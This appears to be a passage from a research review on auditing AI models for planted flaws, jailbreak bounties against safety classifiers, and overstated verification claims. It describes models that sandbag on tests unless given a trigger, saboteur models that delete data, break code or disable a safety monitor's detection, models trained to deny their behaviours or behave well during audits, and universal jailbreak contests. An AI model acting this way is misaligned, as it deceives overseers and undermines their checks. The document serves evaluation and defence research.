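The red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three were sound but designed to look suspicious. One overused double negatives, another sometimes switched languages, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

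The blue team, three or four people at a time, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It could compare each model with a small one it knew to be sound. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each sound model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. In a second phase, which it began without knowing its results from the first, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

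| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a padded small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required 90% confidence to win, but this doesn't explain why the team suspected the wrong models.

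Reading transcripts failed to expose the flaw in Cedar because the model had learned to imitate a weaker one, which made its mistakes look ordinary. The odd habits of the models without the flaw drew attention instead. An AI agent that helped to read the transcripts even flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

Prompting was no more reliable. The team looked for prompts that raised a model's score, on the theory that a sandbagger would improve more because it was hiding ability. They also tried Bible verses, which shouldn't help a sound model. But seemingly random prompts sometimes raised the sound models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' scores, or more.

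Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its mind about Cedar.

The most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution from a test and see how much its score rose. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. But the team ran out of time to try this with the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak sandbagged. It trained Oak on other tests instead, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and dropped its correct suspicion that Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis found that training Oak on one solution to a hacking challenge would have raised its score on those challenges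 by about 35 percentage points.

The same training also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab was not sandbagging. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer could apply it before every test without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that detection would still matter because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also cautions that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that open-ended work may have no correct solution to train on.

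The false alarms depended heavily on the red team's choice of sound models. In an earlier trial game, where the sound models had no distracting habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no sound model. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team can't establish a detection rate. They tried several more methods after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so they don't treat those results as strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

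### Three saboteurs that didn't hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used a game to test the audits Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade the audit. Two sound versions served as decoys.

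Anthropic's automated auditor, a version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Bowman then had two hours to review the results, a job he also does in the company's real audits. He identified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur. In one transcript, a saboteur "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by making its detection functions return nothing.

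The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores did not reflect this evidence. The models without a planted flaw also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to interpret. All three saboteurs would have stood out without human help if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

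Catching three out of three is compatible with a true hit rate of only about 37%, and flagging neither of two sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The result is still useful to Anthropic because it shows where the automated audit loses evidence and why a person needs to read the transcripts.

### AuditBench

AuditBench allows larger comparisons, with 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. They report that, before this second step, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts. The more effective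 method reduced this to about 2%.

An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. At the end of each one, it offered up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
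| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The investigator dictates the start of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made such a difference partly because the investigator neglected its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Other tools distracted it. For example, adjusting a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence by itself and still not help the agent using it. They expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

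A good tool can help an investigator work out what to test. One model had a planted behaviour: it gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It treated everyone else normally, so ordinary questions rarely exposed the behaviour. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

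Interpretability tools were essential to Anthropic's agents in the 2025 game, but in AuditBench they did worse than the best prompting tools. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and investigators differed and the earlier agents could also search the training data. The ranking of tools in AuditBench also depended on how the models were trained. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool could therefore look essential or useless by chance in a game with a single planted flaw.

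AuditBench measures how often investigators find the planted flaw, but not how often they raise false alarms. All 56 models are flawed, and investigators who make nine wrong guesses lose no credit if the tenth is right. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) applies the idea to programs that predict whether patients will die or lose their independence. The researchers reversed the effect of one factor, such as age, in each of eight programs. A language model that could only query the programs found seven of the reversals in all three attempts and never found the eighth, which changed the affected patients' predictions the least. A conventional audit script found all eight, so the language model offered no advantage for this kind of flaw.

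### When real flaws are rare

Games usually contain many flawed models because otherwise they would take too long. Real flaws may be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a tool has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and auditors use it on 1,000 models:

| | Half the models are flawed | One in a hundred is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 500 | 10 |
| Flawed models flagged | 450 | 9 |
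| Sound models flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |

The tool has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both columns. But when flaws are rare, sound models outnumber flawed ones so heavily that most alarms are false, even though only a small share of sound models trigger one. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

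Reporting only overall accuracy would hide the problem. In the second column, a useless tool that passed every model would be right 99% of the time, while the tool in the table would be right only 90% of the time.

The tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. Auditors would have to test about 330 sound models without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. AISI's final game had three sound models, and Anthropic's game with saboteurs had two.

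In the second phase of AISI's game, the blue team flagged one of two sandbaggers and two of three sound models. If those were its true rates, a flag would multiply the odds that a model was sandbagging by 0.75, making sandbagging slightly less likely than before the audit. Five models are far too few to establish those rates, but the example shows why a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

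*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test that could measure both rates on a larger scale. An AI auditor examines research reports containing some deliberately false claims and has to label every claim. Because it labels the sound claims too, the test can measure how often it raises a false alarm.

False alarms do less harm when they are easy to check. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faults in benchmarks, argues that missing a real fault is worse than reporting a doubtful one, because a person can look at the cited evidence and dismiss a false alarm. This also seems right for Anthropic's saboteurs, since a transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is easy to assess. The argument is less convincing for sandbagging, where the evidence may be a rise in a test score that a model that isn't sandbagging could also show.

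### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that develops during ordinary training. The hit rate in a game might therefore be a poor predictor of the hit rate in real audits.

Planted flaws may be easier to audit than unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unplanned flaw may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues add that training on one correct solution was enough to restore the performance of their deliberately underperforming models, but that a model underperforming in pursuit of its own goals might resist such training.

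In other ways, a real sandbagger might be easier to catch than the models in the game. AISI's red team built the sandbagging directly into its models, so the models never had to reason about when to do badly. A real sandbagger might have to work that out, and auditors could then read its reasoning. Taylor and Bloom also think their models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, which would make it pointless to ask them to confess. One sandbagger in the trial game had learned from explicit instructions to underperform. It made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it.

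Nobody knows which effect is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues respond by varying how they plant the flaws, and recommend that auditors distrust any tool that works on only one type of model. This is sensible, though all 14 planted behaviours are still artificial. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* avoids artificial flaws by testing its tool on 12 real defects that a benchmark's authors had confirmed. But this test, unlike one with planted flaws, relies on an earlier audit to find the defects, so it can't count any that everyone has missed.

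Failures in a game are probably more informative than successes. Anthropic's automated auditor missed two saboteurs that weren't trying to hide from it, so there is little reason to rely on it alone to catch one that is hiding. Bowman's success is weaker evidence about careful saboteurs, and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage would be much harder to detect. They also warn that a model might recognise an audit and behave well until it ends.

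The objection matters least when the developer is the suspect. A dishonest company could train its model to deliberately fail safety tests, much as AISI's red team did, so the real flaw would also be a planted one. Taylor and colleagues say their game represents this case, but their rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat detectors that read internal activity. A dishonest company wouldn't have to follow that rule, so these detectors could do worse against it than they did in the game.

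## Safety classifiers and paid public attacks

Designers of auditing games plant a flaw because nobody knows which flaws a real model has. Failure is easier to define for a *safety classifier*, a filter that screens users' requests and a model's replies for a narrow class of dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The filter fails if a dangerous answer reaches the user, so developers can pay strangers to try to get one.

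### Two kinds of error and a running cost

A safety classifier scores how likely each text is to be dangerous, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Harmful content that gets through is a bypass. The opposite error is refusing a harmless request, such as a student's question about chemistry homework. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Nobody could bypass a filter that blocked everything, so a claim that a classifier resists attacks means little without the rate at which it refuses harmless requests. The filter also costs money to run, because it is usually a language model and reads all the traffic.

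Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to write large numbers of example requests and replies (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). These examples are used to train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen replies. The reply classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

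A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak *universal* if it reliably works on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produces detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that someone without scientific training would need help with many steps to make a weapon, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works once is of limited use to such a person, while a universal one in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

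For a test, the developer turns this definition into a fixed list of questions. To win the main prize, an attacker normally needs a single method that gets a detailed enough answer to every question.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic ran its first test through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, described the system to them, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Over two months, 183 people actively participated and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

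A language model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from the replies of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of those replies. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

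But the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made them too strict to be usable. The bounty therefore showed only that a filter this strict could resist these attackers.

### Ten thousand generated attacks

The researchers then trained classifiers that needed less compute to run, gave them a longer list of permitted content, and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. They tested these classifiers automatically with about 10,000 generated prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

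The new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The refusal rate was low partly because the filter covered a narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to all the weapon types in the private bounty, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more for chemistry questions, so people with legitimate reasons to ask about the filter's subject are the most likely to notice it.

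### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Contestants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, gives the results. Nearly 14,000 people tried the challenge. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

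The automated evaluation had found no single method that got the model to answer all of the test questions, but people found one within a week. Contestants can study each failure and adapt, so a low success rate for a fixed set of generated prompts is weak evidence about determined attackers.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign in which a probe, like those in AISI's sandbagging game, screens all traffic. The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activity that the protected model already computes. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the request and the reply together.

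Anthropic tested this design and three others with bounties, raising the top prize to $35,000. It counted an attack as high-risk if the attack got answers to at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
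| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues describe this design as the most robust of the four, but the difference is based on very few attacks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two designs, but it gave those later attackers sample questions and grading checklists, which should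 have made their work easier.

The paper contrasts the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something other than the final design.

The cost saving is much clearer. If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%.

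### If partial answers count

When Anthropic announced the results of the private bounty, the blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that it had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that answered only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The verdict on all three contests depends heavily on this choice:

| What counts as a break | Private bounty, ten questions | Public challenge, eight questions | Final 2026 design, eight questions |
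|---|---|---|---|
| One method answers every question | None | 1 contestant, plus 1 borderline case | None |
| One method answers most questions | 9 reports, with at least seven answers each | No figure | 1 attack, with at least six answers |
| One person answers every question by any means | Nobody, at full detail | 4 contestants | No figure |
| Any question answered | More than 30 reports | 339 contestants | No figure |

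Anthropic's own definition of a universal jailbreak has also varied. Sharma and colleagues require it to work on the "vast majority" of questions, but Cunningham and colleagues require "a majority". Under the second definition, the one high-risk attack on the final design was a universal jailbreak. The main claim in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is narrower, that no attack elicited answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

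Sharma and colleagues defend the strict criterion with a simple model that treats a weapons project as a series of steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They conclude that, for long processes, the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude.

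The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. In their results, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker might also find the missing steps in a textbook. Willison's objection is strongest if the questions that get past the classifiers are ones an attacker couldn't answer elsewhere. A count of answered questions doesn't show whether they are, and Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would actually need answered.

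### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests on biological risks but has published much less about them. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, known as a universal jailbreak. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) announced a similar contest in September 2025. The application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), adds that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation.

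OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still reward partial success at its discretion. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

Participants have to apply or be invited, and OpenAI vets them. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people took part in any of these contests, whether anyone won, or whether it invited winners to attack the repaired system. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone broke a particular safeguard, or how many people did.

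### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI uses its own specialists, and companies give them far more access than participants in public bounty programs get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests, begun in May 2025, of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. AISI received unreleased prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and OpenAI's internal policies. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

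AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, AISI attacked again, and the two teams repeated this cycle through the release of GPT-5 in August. By the end, AISI still found universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that ordinary monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried to develop such an attack.

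Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two organizations could see the classifiers' scores. They attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before and after release, and found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak reflected a broader problem, so it redesigned the system.

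These accounts are more informative than the announcements of OpenAI's bounties, but they come from the companies under test. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as helping both governments and developers, so AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Neither company's account gives a success rate before and after the repairs, so readers have to rely on AISI's judgement that the safeguards improved.

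AISI has also tested systems from different companies and found universal jailbreaks in all of them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI attributed differences in robustness mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026, the month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

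The most favourable recent result is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and other areas. AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. Anthropic reported that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, but that many users considered the safeguards too broad.

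OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra went through internal and external jailbreak testing, followed by repairs. In its account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Anthropic's 4.4%, the 91.5% figure is an average over a set of tests, so it can't rule out a single method that works on nearly every request.

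### Graders, prizes and secrecy

Some of these results depend on automatic graders, which can make mistakes in both directions. In the private bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the checklist rather than the classifiers. They believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated. In the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

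Anthropic replies that most affected contestants ran the grader again, and that only 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. This is a reasonable answer for the headline result, because those two were the most likely to have missed a win through a grading error.

The prizes may be too small to attract the best attackers. The private bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public challenge about $15. Participants in the private bounty also had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Both companies have since raised their top prizes, and Anthropic added a bonus for more detailed answers.

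Anthropic also argues that bounties and specialist teams complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports while specialists find subtler flaws. Its own results support this. No bounty hunter found an attack that got answers to all eight questions on the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's results alone would have made the design look stronger than it was.

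OpenAI's form of secrecy is harder to defend because its agreements cover results as well as methods. A published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, and Sharma and colleagues omit some details of their classifiers "to preserve system security". But the number of participants, hours and successful attacks would do little to help an attacker, and Anthropic has published such figures. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained why its agreements cover results. Its account of AISI's work shows that it can describe vulnerabilities in general terms without revealing how to exploit them.

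The system people use may also differ from the one testers attacked. The private bounty tested a prototype too strict to deploy. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* notes that the GPT-5.5 contest covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that their tests were in some ways easier for attackers than real use. In Anthropic's public challenge, the grader told contestants whether an answer was good enough, and the classifiers stayed the same all week. In normal service, Anthropic could update the classifiers and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't check how well the companies monitor their users.

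Testing only the classifier would miss faults elsewhere in the system that let harmful content through. One report in the private bounty initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens before stopping each answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier had worked, though a malicious user would still have received the text. AISI found a related problem at OpenAI, where faulty product configurations let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

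## How limits are disclosed and attack results are used to win trust

Most people who rely on an assurance tool read its maker's account without ever reading the proofs or watching anyone attack the tool. That account may leave out conditions that the result depends on. Outsiders have compared two such accounts with the technical details behind them. The accounts describe SP1, the zkVM that Google used, and a proof system for AI models from the start-up Attestable.

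### Succinct's 62 instructions

In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that Succinct and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of a newer version of SP1. The claim covered 62 *opcodes*, the basic instructions of a RISC-V processor, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. For each opcode, the two companies aimed to show that SP1's equations agree with RISC-V's official machine-readable specification.

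In the announcement, the team disclosed that it had assumed that Lean's kernel, the program that copied SP1's equations from Rust into Lean, and the mechanism linking SP1's components all worked correctly. It also disclosed that it had proved nothing about memory consistency, the property that a value read from memory is the one last written there.

Succinct did not repeat any of this when it announced that the system was ready for production. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* claims "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and says that the company had mathematically verified all 62 opcodes.

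In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) checked these claims against the published Lean code on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain and had helped fund the verification. He found that "correctness" was too strong a word because the theorems prove only soundness. Soundness means that if a row of the execution trace satisfies SP1's equations, it describes what the specification requires. Proving completeness, which means that every correct run satisfies the equations, would have required reasoning about the program that fills in the trace.

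Each theorem also covers only one instruction, starting from a state that already matches the specification. A reader has to trust the links between the steps to conclude that a whole program ran correctly, and the team assumed those links rather than proving them.

### Axioms, assumptions and an empty theorem

The proofs rely on four axioms beyond Lean's own. Two assume that RISC-V's checks on memory access always pass. Gunton considers this true for SP1, but the calculation was too long for Lean to complete. The third turns off an optional channel between the simulated processor and its host. The fourth assumes that SP1's own memory-protection feature is off. This one matters more to users because, with the feature on, the equations no longer ensure that every instruction comes from the loaded program, and the theorems don't cover such runs.

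Individual theorems have further assumptions, and one of these assumptions hid a bug. The JALR instruction computes a jump address by adding two numbers and then setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the processor should jump to 1,000. SP1 left out the second step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of four, so its prover crashed on a valid instruction. The theorem about JALR also assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it did not cover the cases that caused the crash.

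The Ethereum team found the JALR bug by running SP1 through RISC-V's standard test suite, where it passed 62 of 64 tests. One failure came from the bug, and the other involved an instruction that SP1 has never implemented. Nobody could use the bug to forge a proof, but an attacker might use it to stop an honest service from producing one. Gunton notes that compilers almost never generate the case that triggers the bug. Succinct fixed it in its next release.

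Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. The agent found that the theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers, required the same entry in the trace to be both 0 and 1. No row can meet that condition, so the theorem holds whether or not SP1 handles SLTI correctly. Someone had copied a line from a neighbouring theorem and not removed it. The audit also found four theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory that compared SP1 with the instruction for loading one byte.

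| Opcodes | Who did the proofs | Claimed | Complete and correct | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Nethermind | 41 | 40 | One empty theorem |
| Jumps and branches | Succinct | 10 | 7 | Valid cases of JALR, and any theorem for two others |
| Memory | Succinct | 11 | 4 | Six unfinished proofs, four of them about the wrong instruction, and any theorem for one other |
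| Total | | 62 | 51 | |

Nine of the eleven gaps were opcodes with an unfinished proof or no theorem. Succinct could have found these before the announcement, since unfinished Lean proofs contain the word `sorry`, but it mentioned neither problem in its caveats. The SLTI and byte-loading mistakes were harder to catch, because listing a theorem's axioms doesn't reveal an impossible assumption or a badly chosen specification. One way to catch a theorem with impossible assumptions is to look for a single honest row that meets all its conditions.

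None of these gaps showed that SP1 accepts false proofs. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly, and the corrected theorem was easy to prove. Gunton credits Succinct with stating its main assumptions, but says the announcement contained significant misleading statements, partly from simplifying for a general audience and partly from errors. He recommends that developers prove a few theorems about the whole system instead of many small ones, and have fresh reviewers and an AI check the claims before publication. They should also rebuild the proofs whenever the code changes. Succinct hadn't recorded which version of SP1 its proofs covered.

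The documentation for Succinct's newer verification project, *SP1 Lean*, is much easier to check. It separates what the project proves from what it assumes, and reports that every soundness theorem uses only Lean's standard axioms. It also identifies the five places where the project's completeness work is unfinished, and states that the result is not yet an end-to-end proof of the zkVM. Gunton reviewed the earlier proofs, so these claims about *SP1 Lean* are still the developers' own account.

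Succinct has also published mistakes in its own work. When Dalal and his colleagues had Claude formalize the theorems behind their zero-knowledge tool, they found that one protocol offered a slightly weaker form of secrecy than their paper claimed. They also caught Claude defining malicious provers without some of the information a real attacker would have by that point. Lean would have accepted a theorem based on that definition, and a reader who saw only "proved sound" would have assumed that the theorem covered stronger attackers than it did.

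### Attestable's impossible problem

Attestable says it can prove what an AI system computed without revealing the model or the data. In a post announcing $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026, the company claimed that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze compared this announcement with a technical post on the company's blog, which describes a more limited system.

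The prover handles at most 16,000 tokens of text, one-sixteenth of what the model in Attestable's case study, Google's Gemma 4 31B, can handle. The prover also replaces the model's matrix multiplications with whole-number versions, although elsewhere the technical post says that the system uses floating point for "almost all" operations. Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, so "almost all" could mislead a customer who wants proof about the model in its usual form. Attestable calls its measurements "alpha results" and describes the limits as temporary.

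The measurements are impressive if they hold up. Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for a single text of 16,000 tokens. At that speed, the longest proof would take about five minutes. But Attestable published neither the total proving time nor the memory required, so an outsider can't tell whether the reported speed covers all the work. It also says an ordinary processor can check a proof in under 0.7 seconds, compared with about 17 seconds for FlashProve, although the two companies tested different models and text lengths.

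Its security claim is even harder to assess. Attestable says the system has 100 bits of security, meaning a forger would need roughly 2^100 attempts. In proof systems of this kind, the figure depends on how many random checks the verifier makes and how likely each one is to catch a cheater. If each check caught a cheater half the time, a cheater would have a 2^-80 chance of passing 80 checks. The developers could supply the remaining 20 bits by making the prover solve a puzzle that takes about a million steps before each attempt. Attestable disclosed neither these details nor a soundness analysis, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the figure. As of 12 August, noze also found no public software for repeating the measurements.

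The claims may still be true, but outsiders can catch errors only when they have enough information to check the result. noze gives an example from *The Cost of Intelligence*, a cryptography paper that says proving a small model's calculation takes around 1,000 times the resources needed to run it. The paper's timings are 0.6 seconds for proving and 0.008 seconds for running, a ratio of 75. noze could spot the discrepancy because the paper included both timings.

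Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, made a broader claim in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*: "We mathematically prove what everyone does." He hopes the technology will become part of regulation and of agreements between organisations. But a proof about one calculation does not cover others, so a laboratory could submit valid proofs for its approved model while running a forbidden one on another server. An inspector would need some other way to find that server.

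The investment is also weak evidence that the system works. Bar-On told CTech that Attestable raised the money in November 2025, nine months before the announcement. Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* reported in February 2026 that investors had valued the company at $71 million before it had developed a product. The investors were probably judging the founders, two of whom had worked at StarkWare, more than a finished prover.

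### Contests that nobody wins

A company can also try to win trust by offering a prize for breaking its product. In his 1998 essay *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier argues that a product that survives such a contest isn't obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest.

Many contests withhold the design, although real attackers may obtain it by taking the product apart. Organisers also rarely know how much serious work the contestants did. Ten people who each spend 100 hours might all try the same dozen attacks, and they might not be skilled. Schneier adds that skilled analysts have little reason to enter. In 1998 he considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for a competent analyst. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, and someone with a one in five chance of winning could justify only 16 hours. Anthropic's classifier bounties paid $15 to $20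 per estimated hour.

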